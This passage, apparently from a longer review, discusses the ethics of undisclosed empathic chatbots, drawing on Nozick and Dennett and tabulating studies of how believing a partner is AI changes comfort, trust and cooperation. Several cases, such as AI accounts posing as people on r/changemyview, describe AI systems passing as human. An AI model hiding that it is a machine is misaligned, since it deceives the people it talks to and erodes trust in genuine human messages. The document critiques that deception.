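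A comforting message from a hidden bot is like a very small experience machine. Suppose the person with the bad week gets a kind reply, feels relieved and never learns who wrote it. The evening feels exactly the same whether a stranger or a bot wrote the reply. Anyone who thinks the evening went better with the stranger, even slightly, has to accept that the reply's benefit includes more than how it felt. The recipient was glad because they believed somebody had noticed, and with the bot that belief was false.

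Defenders of the recipient's point of view can reply that intuitions about the machine are unreliable. People may refuse to plug in because they would have to give up their real life, and they tend to prefer what they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they had been living in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. A single message from a bot also replaces very little, and someone who gets comfort from one at midnight may have had nobody else to ask.

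The user of an openly labelled chatbot knows what is answering, so the chatbot isn't an experience machine. Nozick's argument therefore counts mainly against hidden bots, which Inzlicht and colleagues also reject. They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to offer empathic AI without transparency, and write that users deserve to know. If only feelings counted, a comforting lie that nobody discovered would do no wrong. But "deserve" suggests that people have a claim to the truth even when it makes them feel worse, which goes beyond the practical objection they could make that people often discover such lies.

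Their opponents can object further, because a label corrects only the false belief that the partner is human. Someone who takes comfort in a chatbot's love may know it is a chatbot and still be wrong about whether it loves them. How much that matters surely depends on the relationship. Few people would mind having discussed ice cream with a bot, but someone who learned that their closest friend of ten years was a program would hardly be consoled by having enjoyed the conversations.

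### Counterfeit people

Nozick's machine deceives only the people inside it, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about what hidden bots do to everyone else. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 article in The Atlantic, he compared programs that pass as human with counterfeit money. Someone who receives a forged note and spends it loses nothing, but forgery harms everyone who uses money by giving them a reason to distrust genuine notes. Dennett wanted governments to punish people who create fake people or pass them on. He also suggested a technical safeguard, modelled on the pattern that many photocopiers use to detect banknotes and block copying.

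This argument holds even if a hidden bot leaves the person it talks to better off, because it harms others, such as honest writers who come under suspicion and crisis counsellors who have to convince people in distress that they are talking to a human.

The comparison with money has limits. Zhu and Molnar's participants didn't mark Alex down when nobody mentioned AI, so AI use hadn't noticeably lowered their trust in an ordinary message by November 2024. The issuer of banknotes can also mark the genuine ones, whereas a rule that bots must identify themselves relies on the people who run the bots to label them. If most companies obeyed such a rule, people might assume even more readily that an unlabelled stranger is human, which would help the bots that broke it.

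Disclosure wouldn't prevent every harm to other people, either. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that chatbots will lead people to stop seeking empathy from one another and stop giving it. Asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition and may bring unwelcome advice, while a chatbot is always available and compassionate. In the 28-day study of ChatGPT users, people who discussed personal topics became less inclined to take such matters to a human, though this was based only on what they said they would do.

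### The cases side by side

Most of the losses in the table come from believing that the partner is a machine, whether or not it is one. The measures differ too much to compare the sizes of the losses.

| Case | What people believed | What was true | What researchers measured | How value moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum's secretary | A program was answering | A program | Nothing (an anecdote) | She reportedly wanted privacy to talk to it |
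| Ho, Hancock and Miner | A person or a chatbot | A person | Mood, feeling understood, warmth | No detectable difference between labels |
| Kleinert and colleagues | A person or an AI | Prepared answers by students or an AI | Closeness | Lower with the AI label, but still rose during the exchange |
| Yin and colleagues | A person or an AI | Either | Feeling heard | Lower with the AI label, higher with the AI's words |
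| Rubin and colleagues | A person or an AI | An AI | Empathy and support | Lower with the AI label |
| *Attitudes towards AI counseling* | A person at first, then an AI | An AI | Quality of support | Fell when people learned the truth |
| Wenger and colleagues | The true source, which they had chosen | Either | Choices and feeling heard | People chose humans more often but rated the AI higher |
| Shi and colleagues | The true source | Either | Empathy and satisfaction | Higher with the AI among people who had chosen it |
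| Zhu and Molnar | No information, "could be either", or AI | An AI | Impression of the sender | Compared with the human label: unchanged, slightly lower, much lower |
| Crisis helpline | Possibly an AI | A human counsellor | Clients' remarks | Some clients became frustrated or left |
| Koko | A person helped by a bot, according to the company | A person with a GPT-3 draft | Recipients' ratings | Higher than for messages people wrote alone |
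| r/changemyview | Presumably a person | An AI | Deltas | More than human members earned, then anger when the truth came out |
| Sales calls | A chatbot, if it identified itself | A chatbot | Purchases | About 80% lower with disclosure at the start |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A person or a bot | Either | Cooperation | Lower with a supposed bot |
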